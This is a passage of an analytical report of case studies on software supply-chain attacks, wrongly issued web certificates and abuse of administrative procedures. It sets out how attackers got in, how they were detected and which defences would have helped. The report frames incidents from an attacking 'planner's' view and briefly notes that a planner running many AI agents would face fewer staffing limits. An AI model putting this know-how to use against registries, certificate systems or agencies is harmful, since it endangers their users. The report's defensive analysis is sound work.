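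Longer tracing increases the risk of freezing an innocent person's money. For example, the thief may have used stolen funds to buy someone's car. The new rules address this by requiring each institution to investigate before it returns anything, and to take money back only from users whose fraud it has confirmed. The seller should keep the payment in the end, but may be unable to use it during the investigation.

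Banco Central do Brasil describes these measures without estimating how much fraud they have prevented. Their effects would be hard to separate, because the payment limit and the longer reach of the 72-hour hold began in the same month and the other changes followed soon after. The attack on Banco do Nordeste came after the limit took effect, but it is weak evidence about whether the limit works, since the limit may not have applied to that bank. A useful test would compare institutions just inside the rule's scope with those just outside it, counting attempted thefts as well as successful ones.

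## Case reports: compromised software updates and packages

Software updates are rarely held for review before installation. Many programs automatically find and install new versions and give them the same access as the old ones, so whoever controls the next release can run code on a large share of users' computers within hours. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through such an update, and a faulty file in a CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed millions of machines.

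Fixes travel by the same route and just as fast. Suppose users install the newest version at random moments, every *m* days on average. After *t* days, the share of users who have a particular release is

1 − exp(−*t*/*m*).

Updating software less often reduces the chance of installing a malicious release but delays security fixes. If a malicious release is available for three hours, about 12% of users who update daily install it, compared with fewer than 2% of those who update weekly. But a week after a publisher fixes a dangerous flaw, 37% of the weekly updaters still don't have the fix, while almost all the daily updaters do.

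Four attacks show how much the results can vary. Three compromised SolarWinds, which sells software for monitoring computer networks; xz, a compression library that almost every version of Linux includes; and axios, a popular npm package. The fourth, ChainDrop, was a worm, a malicious program that spread by itself from one npm package to another.

| Attack | Potential reach | Release to detection | Confirmed harm | Cleanup |
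|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | More than eight months | Break-ins at nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies | Months of investigation |
| xz, 2024 | A large share of Linux servers | Five weeks | None known | Return to an older version within days |
| axios, March 2026 | About 100 million downloads a week | About 40 minutes | Infections in several industries, no public total | Removal in under three hours, then replacement of stolen passwords and keys |
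| ChainDrop, August 2026 | About 2 billion downloads a month | Six minutes | At least 14 organisations compromised | Removals began within two hours, but source code stayed infected for longer |

### SolarWinds and xz

The SolarWinds intruders got into the system that turns the company's source code into finished software. They used it to add their own code to updates, which SolarWinds signed as genuine and issued between March and June 2020. The American government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

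SolarWinds said that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, a total equal to about 0.6% of 18,000. The share of customers with an affected version who were broken into is probably lower, because American officials said that about 30% of the campaign's known victims had no direct connection with SolarWinds. For most of the 18,000, the harm was having to disconnect the software and find out whether anyone had used it against them.

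The intruders had good reasons to be selective, since every further break-in risked detection and took skilled people's time. A planner with much more labour, such as one running many AI agents, would still have to consider the risk of detection but would be less limited by staff time.

The attack on xz came from a contributor to the project, so it needed no break-in. Using the name Jia Tan, the contributor began sending useful improvements in 2021. The next year several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin had explained that xz was an unpaid hobby and that he had limited capacity for it. Jia Tan eventually gained publishing rights, and in February 2024 released a version with hidden code that would have let the code's author into servers through their remote-login program.

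Linux distributors, which assemble and test complete versions of the system, usually put new software into trial versions first. When the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund exposed the malicious xz releases on 29 March, they had reached trial versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has confirmed a break-in through them. Ubuntu's developers still delayed a trial version by a week to rebuild all its packages as a precaution.

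### Three hours of axios

JavaScript programs use axios to exchange data with websites. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 101 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of a deception that lasted about two weeks. Someone posing as the founder of a real company won the maintainer's trust and got them to install a malicious program, which gave the attacker control of the maintainer's computer and access to their npm account.

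The first malicious release appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second followed about 40 minutes later. npm removed both at 03:15. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, people and machines downloaded axios about 1.7 million times in those 2 hours and 54 minutes. Probably far fewer computers were infected, because many projects had lockfiles that kept them on an older, safe version, and one automated system can download the same package hundreds of times a day.

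SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the first confirmed infection 89 seconds after the compromised package was published. The security company TrendAI (2026) saw activity consistent with the attack in nine industries, including government, finance and healthcare, but didn't say how many organisations it affected.

Removing the package from npm did not help computers that had already run it. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, told affected organisations in *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) to restore their systems to a known safe state and replace any credentials, such as passwords and keys, that the attacker might have copied.

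### How many packages ChainDrop infected

ChainDrop descends from a worm called Shai-Hulud. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Shai-Hulud altered its first npm package on 14 September 2025. The worm searched developers' machines for access tokens, which let software publish a package without a person logging in. It then used the tokens to publish infected versions of more packages.

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that more than 500 packages were removed, and CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) says that the worm compromised over 500. But Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 versions. The GitHub and CISA figures probably count versions, since a worm can publish several infected versions of the same package.

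The same confusion followed ChainDrop, which began on 4 August 2026 after an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reported more than 430 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300. Both numbers seem to come from a single count, which HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives as 434 packages and 1,381 versions. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, also refers to more than 1,300 versions, not packages, in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

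The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) attributes a third early figure to the security company Aikido, of at least 868 packages with the same 1,381 versions. Somebody may have counted every package twice, since 868 is exactly twice 434, but nobody has explained the difference.

Later counts found many more versions but hardly any more packages. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) listed 444 packages and 2,212 versions by that evening. *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages* (Smith, 2026) cites another monitoring firm's count of 444 packages and 2,234 versions, all published within 3 hours and 43 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* describes 11 original packages and 433 later ones, also 444 in total. The best estimate is therefore about 440 packages and 2,200 versions, or five malicious versions per package.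 npm doesn't seem to have published its own total.

CSA Singapore puts the affected packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month, but that total probably counts many installations several times. Infosecurity Magazine gives 565 million monthly downloads for flat-cache and 557 million for file-entry-cache, and keyv's 127 million a week comes to about 550 million a month. These three figures are probably so close because file-entry-cache uses flat-cache, which uses keyv, so one installation often fetches all three.

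Many users of keyv were also safe by default. Its malicious release had a new leading version number, which by convention marks an update that may break existing code. npm's usual version range doesn't accept such a release automatically, and Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the previous series stayed clean. The malicious releases of some related packages had only small version changes, which the usual range accepts.

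Confirmed harm is much smaller than any of these totals. Likhith counted at least 14 compromised organisations. The true number is probably higher, because each security company sees only part of what happens, and a firm may not know somebody copied its keys. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the attackers had potentially exposed systems at many organisations.

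npm began removing infected versions within about two hours, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*. But Chainguard found the malicious files still in keyv's source code after npm had restored clean releases, so the real maintainer could have published them again by accident. Cancelling stolen tokens also required care. Microsoft found that the worm could install a component that did damage when the owner cancelled a token, and advised victims to replace their credentials from a clean machine.

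### Luck, scanners and people who could act

FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, uncovered the SolarWinds attack after noticing a suspicious login. A second phone had been registered for logging in to an employee's account, but the employee told security staff they hadn't registered it. FireEye's investigators then traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds update. Wired later reported that the Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from a trial copy of the same software in May 2020, but neither SolarWinds nor the outside investigators found the cause.

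The discovery of the xz attack depended more on chance. Freund was measuring the speed of a database on a trial version of Debian when he saw that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. If the hidden code had run faster, he might have had no reason to investigate, and the release might have reached stable versions of Linux. Once he was suspicious, it helped that the code was open source, because he could read what the library did without asking permission.

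Socket, one of the companies that now scan new npm packages automatically, flagged the first malicious keyv release within six minutes, according to ThreatCluster's *Keyv and Cacheable npm Packages Compromised with Malicious Payloads* (2026). A worm that steals keys and republishes hundreds of packages in an afternoon is conspicuous. Scanners might not have found the SolarWinds code as quickly, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

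The compromised Axios releases stayed on npm for two and a quarter hours after people outside the project spotted the attack at about 01:00. They reported it on the project's public page, but the attacker used the hijacked account to delete their reports. Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware* (2026) explains that another collaborator tried to respond but lacked the rights to lock the account out, and had to ask npm's staff for help. Intruders also blocked messages at Bangladesh Bank, by sabotaging the system that should have received New York's questions. A second administrator, and a way to report emergencies outside the project's own page, might have avoided much of the delay in removing the Axios releases.

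### Stronger logins and shorter publishing rights

An attacker can use a fake website to trick a maintainer into typing a password and a six-digit code, then immediately enter both on the real site. A physical security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site's address. GitHub announced in 2025 that it would move npm maintainers from codes to this kind of login. The change would probably have prevented a theft a week before the first Shai-Hulud worm, in which a maintainer fell for a message impersonating npm's support staff. According to Briefly, the attackers infected 18 packages with more than 2.5 billion weekly downloads.

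A security key would have been less useful to the axios maintainer, because the attacker already controlled the computer the maintainer used to log in. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had a legitimate account. It is unclear whether a key would have helped against ChainDrop, because Microsoft thinks the attacker started with stolen credentials, while Chainguard wrote that the method was still unknown.

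Since June 2026, GitHub has blocked important npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. TrendAI reports that the axios attacker changed the address. If the change came before the first malicious release, the rule would have given the maintainer three days to recover the account. The rule does not help if an intruder neither changes the address nor uses a recovery code.

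Limiting how long tokens last works against worms in a different way, by reducing the chance that a maintainer has a working token when the worm arrives. GitHub plans a maximum of seven days, and this can stop even a fast worm like ChainDrop, which did its work in less than four hours. Suppose each infected maintainer would lead to three more if tokens didn't expire. If maintainers publish once every 12 weeks and create a one-week token each time, a worm that arrives at a random moment finds a working token only one time in 12. Each infected maintainer then leads to an average of 0.25 more, and the worm dies out. These numbers are invented, and the busiest maintainers may always have a working token.

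Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The registry accepts releases from an automated process that the project has named, and gives that process permission to publish only while it runs. PyPI introduced this in 2023 and npm in July 2025. But an intruder who can interfere with the process can still misuse it. In May 2026 attackers used the TanStack project's own trusted process to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes, as Vulners' *Malware in @tanstack packages* (2026) records.

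A project also has to close its older publishing routes. According to the security company Elastic, ChainDrop spread further only when it found a token that could publish without a second login step. Almost a year earlier, GitHub had said it would remove the option to skip that step when publishing from a developer's own machine, but it planned to phase in its changes to avoid disrupting maintainers' work.

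Staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, holds a new release until somebody approves it with a second login step. It would probably have stopped the TanStack releases, and the ChainDrop releases too if the attacker couldn't also log in to npm as the maintainer. It is optional, and projects that publish dozens of packages at once may find it tedious. It would not have stopped the xz release, because Jia Tan could have approved it. Requiring a different person's approval would have been a better safeguard there, but about half of the most-downloaded npm packages have only one maintainer.

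### Signed build records

A signed build record identifies the source code and automated process used to build a release. For axios, the lack of a record was a useful warning. TrendAI reports that genuine releases in the main series came through trusted publishing, but the attacker published directly from the stolen account. Willison also noticed that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. A tool that rejects releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, like the setting Santos-Grueiro tested, would probably have blocked the malicious release in the main series.

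ChainDrop's first releases had valid records because the attacker put malicious files into keyv's source code and let the project's own process build them. The records correctly described where the code came from. The Next Web quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that such a record "cannot prove the commit was authorised" (a commit is a change to the source code). The article also says that every infected version had a valid record, which is probably wrong. Microsoft found that many infected versions matched no change in the public source code, because the worm had altered the finished packages directly. Comparing releases with their source would have caught many of these versions, but not the first releases.

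In the SolarWinds attack, a build record would have correctly named the company's own build system, but the intruders controlled that system. A better test is to build the same source code on separate systems and compare the results. The comparison would have revealed the intruders' code unless they had got into all the systems. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds after the attack.

The xz attack might have been harder if an automated system had built the releases from the public source code alone. The instructions that activated the hidden code were in the release files that Jia Tan uploaded but not in the public source, so such a build would have left them out. Jia Tan could have added them to the source, but other developers would have been more likely to notice them there.

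### Waiting before installing

After the axios attack, CISA recommended that organisations install only releases that are at least seven days old. This would have kept out both axios releases and most or all of ChainDrop's. GitHub's three-day wait would also have been long enough, but it applies to updates that Dependabot proposes, not to packages that developers install by hand.

Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. If every user waits a week and nobody examines the release until then, the attack starts a week later. The scanners reduce this risk because they inspect packages without waiting for a victim. Chainguard, which sells access to checked packages, says that scanning and waiting periods kept ChainDrop away from all its customers. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because others detected the worm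 quickly.

Waiting a week to install updates would have made no difference to most SolarWinds customers, and the malicious xz code stayed hidden for 34 days. Linux's stable versions avoided it because their distributors often wait many months before adopting a new release. Few companies could wait that long to update all their software, because they would be running code with known flaws. An organisation that follows CISA's advice needs someone who can approve an urgent fix early. That person should check that the flaw is real, since an attacker could also present a malicious release as urgent.

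### What money for maintainers could buy

SolarWinds had revenue of about $1 billion in 2020, so money alone doesn't keep a publisher safe. Money could still help projects like xz, where the attacker exploited one unpaid maintainer's lack of time. With a paid colleague, Collin would have been harder for strangers to press into sharing control. But Jia Tan did useful work for about two years, so a donor who wanted to support xz in 2023 might well have paid the attacker.

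Donors would therefore do better to pay for independent checks than only for more hours of maintenance. One person could write the code, and another, whom the first didn't choose, could compare each release with its public source and look at anything unexpected. If this took two hours per release, and each of the 730 high-impact PyPI packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues identified had ten releases a year, the work would take 14,600 hours a year, or about eight full-time reviewers. They would miss some well-hidden code, but they would be looking for mismatches like the one in the xz release files.

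## Case reports: wrongly issued web certificates

Only approved authorities can issue certificates that browsers accept, whereas anyone can publish a package on npm. But there are hundreds of these authorities, and any one of them can generally vouch for any address, so a bank that chooses a careful authority isn't protected from a careless one in another country. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes every authority at the top of the system as a single point of failure.

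Suppose 100 authorities each have a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder issue a false certificate. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If 99 of them cut their own risk to 0.1% but the last one has a risk of 10%, the overall chance is still about 18%, and the careless authority accounts for more than half of it. A planner can also look for that authority instead of choosing one at random.

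To spy on people with a false certificate, an attacker also has to divert their traffic to a server the attacker controls. This is probably easier for someone with influence over a country's networks.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, issued certificates for ordinary websites and Dutch government services. *Black Tulip*, the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder broke into the outer part of its network on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. After eight days of attempts, the intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

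The investigators identified 531 false certificates for 53 different names. There may have been more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the problem on 19 July, when they repaired an automatic daily check that had stopped working and it showed certificates that did not match the company's records. They cancelled the ones they could find and brought in a security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the break-in, but they had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites.

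Attackers used this certificate in August to impersonate Google to people in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user there asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The certificate passed the standard checks, but Chrome had an extra one for Google's own sites.

Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, so the investigators could use DigiNotar's records to estimate the number of victims. Checks on the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates the number of people, since several can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not make these checks.

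Until September, DigiNotar's service for checking certificates accepted ones that the company had no record of issuing. It began rejecting them that month on the advice of Fox-IT, the security company that led the investigation. Making this change in July, when DigiNotar found the first false certificates, would probably have protected many of the people affected in Iran.

DigiNotar's software could have produced false certificates that closely resembled real ones, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Replacing its certificates took longer, and most of the remaining public ones stayed valid until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using some after that,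 with extra security measures.

### How public certificate logs work

DigiNotar found its first false certificates within nine days, but Google had no way to see that they existed. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, gives the owners of web addresses that information. Treitz and Künnemann explain how it works:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority normally sends a draft to several logs.
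2. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has at least two promises, or three if it lasts more than 180 days.
5. Owners, or firms they hire, search the logs for certificates that they did not request.

The design also makes it hard for an operator to remove an entry later. The operator computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate does. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. Changing any entry changes this final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log with *n* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂(*n*) hashes, or 30 for a billion certificates.

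A dishonest log operator could still sign a promise to publish a certificate and never publish it. None of the browsers that Treitz and Künnemann found information on queries the log directly, partly because a query would reveal which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead sends Google a random sample of promises from users who have opted in, and Google checks that the logs include the certificates. In a formal model, Treitz and Künnemann proved that basic logging identifies the guilty party only if the log operator is honest, and that audits like Chrome's remove this requirement.

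Sampling works much better against mass spying than against a small operation. If Google checked one use in 10,000, it would almost certainly catch an attack on 300,000 people but would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching an attack on ten.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log entry protects people only if someone reads it. Cloudflare, an American internet company, runs a free service at the numeric address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the addresses incorrectly.

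Fina cancelled five of the certificates within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for nine to 103 days. All 12 were in the public logs, but nobody raised a public alarm until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first.

Cloudflare failed to notice the certificates, though it should have been among the companies best able to, because it runs a public log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numeric addresses, its filters were too crude for the number of certificates it manages, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Its staff also misjudged two outside reports in early September. Once the right team saw a third report, on a public mailing list, Microsoft blocked the certificates within 11 hours and Fina cancelled the remaining ones the next morning.

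Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had misused the certificates. The potential harm was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most software that makes this kind of lookup doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so any that trusted Fina would have accepted unlogged ones too.

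A large company can't realistically read the logs by hand. Authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, and usually only the owner of an address knows which ones are genuine. A company with 10,000 certificates that each last 398 days would see about 25 new entries of its own per day, or more than 200 if they lasted 47 days. Software can compare these entries with a list of the company's requests and show staff only the mismatches, but someone has to keep the list complete.

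### How browsers withdraw trust

Browser makers can act on evidence from the logs by removing an authority from their approved lists. Symantec was one of the largest authorities when people found logged certificates that it should not have issued. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year, and Chrome completed the change in late 2018. Browser makers can remove even a very large authority, but they may need more than a year to avoid breaking its customers' websites.

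Removing a certificate authority is easier when the removal applies only to new certificates. In 2024 Google and Mozilla decided that Chrome and Firefox would stop trusting certificates Entrust issued after November of that year, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. The browsers would still accept older certificates. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to keep supplying its customers through another authority, SSL.com.

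Google has also withdrawn Chrome's default trust from two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, which announced the change, explains that an authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. The change applied to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, which describes the case as part of a recurring pattern of authorities failing to meet their obligations. Google's standard partly addresses the problem of the weakest authority, because a small, careless authority offers little value to offset its risk.

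Stolen or exposed keys require a much faster response. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were compromised. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) attributes the compromise to a mistake eMudhra made when generating the keys in April 2025. Anyone who had obtained one of these keys could have impersonated any website to software that trusted the key.

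Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Chrome's users did not have to restart their browsers, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). The logs contained no certificates signed with these keys during the 18 months of exposure. Browsers that require logging would therefore not have accepted a false certificate signed with them, provided the log operators were honest. Many other programs neither require logging nor receive lists of blocked keys, so they needed software updates.

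The mistake ended eMudhra's website certificate business, Mithun MK reports in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*. DigiNotar also lost its business, but only after attackers had used one of its certificates against roughly 300,000 people. Mozilla's *eMudhra* record of the incident was still open on 10 November.

A few browser makers decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust. They can remove an authority much as SWIFT can cut a bank off from its messaging network. Browser makers have used this power to improve security, but a mistaken removal could disable many websites.

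### Checks from several places

A certificate authority can honestly check who controls a web address and still get the wrong answer. Networks announce which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic in part of the world. If the authority runs its check from there, it may reach the attacker's server instead of the owner's. Attackers have obtained fraudulent certificates this way, according to SecurityWeek's *New Issuance Requirements Improve HTTPS Certificate Validation*.

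Authorities now have to repeat the check from several distant places. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers, sets the rules. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* gives this timetable, which also shortens the life of certificates:

| From | Extra places that must run the check | Longest certificate lifetime | Longest time an authority may reuse a check |
|---|---|---|---|
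| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 5 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 5 | 47 days | 10 days |

These are minimum numbers of places, which must be at least 500 km apart. With up to five of them, only one may disagree with the authority's main check. Suppose a diversion has a 30% chance of affecting any given place, independently of the others. It would fool a single check 30% of the time, the main check and at least three of four others 2.5% of the time, and the main check and at least four of five others 0.9% of the time. The real improvement is probably smaller, because on a connected network a diversion that affects one place is more likely to affect another.

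Checking an address from more places doesn't help when its official record is false, because every place receives the same wrong answer. Around the end of September 2026, attackers took over the registries for addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the attackers changed the records and obtained certificates for several Google addresses and for addresses belonging to other organisations. Google had no reason to think the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

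CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that 32 certificates were found in the certificate logs. Twelve covered Google and YouTube addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). Chrome blocked the certificates for Google's sites, and its team then searched the logs to find and block those for other victims' sites. Nobody could have protected DigiNotar's victims this way in 2011.

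Google advises owners to watch the logs and to publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their addresses. Authorities have had to check such records since 2017, so an owner can use one to tell all other authorities to refuse. This works only if an authority follows the rules and the record is genuine. An attacker who controls the official records for an address may be able to change this one too, so owners still need to watch the logs.

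### Shorter lifetimes and their cost

When the current rules began in 2012, a certificate could last five years. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues for reducing the limit to 47 days because a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be wrong. Authorities can cancel a certificate early, but they don't always do so on time, and browsers can't always find out. By contrast, a browser can check an expiry date without contacting a server.

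People often lose control of a web address while its certificate is still valid. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) contacted servers daily and found some still using certificates from before the address's registration ended. In some cases, somebody else had already taken over the address. The count is a minimum because the researchers tried only each server's last known location.

A short certificate lifetime would have done little against the DigiNotar attack. If the Google certificate was issued on 10 July, the day of the first false ones, a 47-day limit would have made it expire on 26 August, after weeks of spying and only two days before the Gmail user posted the warning. Short lifetimes are more useful when nobody notices a problem for months. A 47-day limit would have cut the Fina certificate's lifetime from 103 days to 47. Short lifetimes don't stop someone who holds an authority's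 signing key, because they can keep making new certificates.

The ballot passed with 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted supported it. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, called the final reduction from 100 days to 47 too drastic. It warned that websites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Their visitors would have no protection from eavesdroppers, which could be worse than using an old certificate.

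Frequent renewal also makes websites more dependent on the authority being available. If every site renews when a third of its certificate's lifetime is left, an authority issuing 398-day certificates could stop working for more than four months before any of them expired. With 47-day certificates, the first would expire after about 16 days, and about 14% would have expired after 20 days. One authority serves about two-thirds of websites, so sites need renewal software that can switch to another authority automatically. A long failure would be much less serious if most sites had such software, though the other authorities would also need enough capacity.

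Strict enforcement can break websites without any attack. In October 2026, 403,643 certificates lost their validity because of an error in GoDaddy's documentation, as Antipov (2026) reports in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* ("403,643 certificates into the bin"). Government sites were among those affected, and visitors saw security warnings. Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to plan for cancelling many certificates at once and to test those plans. Automatic renewal should make such events less disruptive, because it lets sites replace their certificates at short notice without staff.

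From 15 September 2027, Chrome will also limit each authority to two active top-level website keys, according to DigiCert. Fewer keys should be easier to protect, but more websites will depend on each one.

### Whether certificates are harder to exploit than in 2011

The best count of certificate errors over time, *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar and colleagues, 2018), covers only part of the period. Kumar and colleagues used software to check whether certificates followed the technical rules. They found that errors had become much rarer since 2012, and only 0.02% of certificates issued in 2017 had one. Most of the improvement came from a few large authorities, while many small ones still made regular mistakes. The errors counted were mainly errors of form, so the study doesn't show how often an authority gave a certificate to the wrong person.

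The certificate system is now harder to exploit against people using a major browser. In 2011, an attacker who obtained a false certificate could use it for weeks without leaving a public record. Today the browser will normally reject a certificate unless its issuer has sent it to public logs, and browser makers can block a false one within hours of a report. Long, secret surveillance is therefore much riskier for the attacker. There is less protection against someone who needs the certificate for only an afternoon, because the website's owner may not see the log entry in time.

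Anyone who controls a web address's official records can still reliably get a certificate for it, as the attacks on the three country registries showed. Fina's mistakes and eMudhra's faulty keys each went unreported for 18 months, and neither authority discovered its own problem. No known victims resulted, but that may have been luck.

Software other than browsers has improved least, because much of it still accepts certificates that aren't in any log. Requiring logging there would remove the easiest place to use a false certificate secretly. It would also cause failures in older devices that can't receive updates, so their makers would have to introduce the requirement gradually.

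## Case reports: abuse of administrative procedures

The attackers who took over three country registries got valid certificates because certificate authorities relied on official records. Government offices also act on statements they haven't checked, and the law often requires them to. An agency may have to accept any filing in proper form, answer it, or pay a claim by a deadline. A planner who knows these duties can predict what the agency will do. Standard forms make its actions even easier to predict, as James Scott's work on legibility suggests.

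The duties also protect people from officials. A clerk who is free to refuse a form can refuse one from a political opponent, and someone who has just lost a job needs money before the rent is due. An agency therefore can't protect itself by refusing or delaying requests at will. It has to add checks that apply to everyone, so honest people bear part of the burden.

A false filing works about as reliably as the procedure itself if the agency's acceptance alone produces a payment or an entry on a register. But if an official still has to be persuaded, a planner can only count on the filing to use up staff time.

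### False comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proceeding drew more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

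Almost all the fake comments came from three sources. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for the repeal, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million, also in favour. The firms the industry campaign hired had copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach.

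The repeal went ahead, but the fake comments probably didn't decide it. About 9.3 million of them opposed the repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so a commission swayed by their number would have kept the rules. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both had to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies don't have to weigh the number of comments.

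The industry campaign had the more modest aim of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to its internal documents. That may have made the decision easier to defend in public, but nobody can measure that effect from the comments. The clearer harm was to people whose names appeared under opinions they had never expressed, and to people who wrote genuine comments, which made up only about a fifth of the total. Three of the firms later agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost.

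### Unemployment claims during the pandemic

In 2020 American states had to pay unemployment benefits to unprecedented numbers of people, partly through four new emergency programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explains in *More fraud has been found in federal COVID funding* that this demand and the need to pay quickly both increased the risk of fraud.

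GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11–15% of all benefits paid. GAO compared a sample of payments with other federal records and used statistical methods to estimate the total. The Department of Labor objected that the result was probably too high, and GAO defended its method. GAO's earlier estimate of over $60 billion was cruder. It applied the low end of the regular programme's fraud rate to all the programmes, so GAO advised caution in using it.

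By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion. The recovered amount was 23% of the fraud they found, but only about 1% of the fraud GAO estimates. Even if the true total were $60 billion, they would have recovered 2%. Most of the money was permanently lost, so checks before payment are much more valuable than trying to recover it later.

Fast payment also did a great deal of good. GAO's percentages imply total benefits of about $900 billion, of which at least $765 billion was not fraudulent. Some of that was overpaid by mistake, but much of it supported households that had suddenly lost their income. Checking every claim before paying would have delayed their money too.

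### Forged emergency requests for user data

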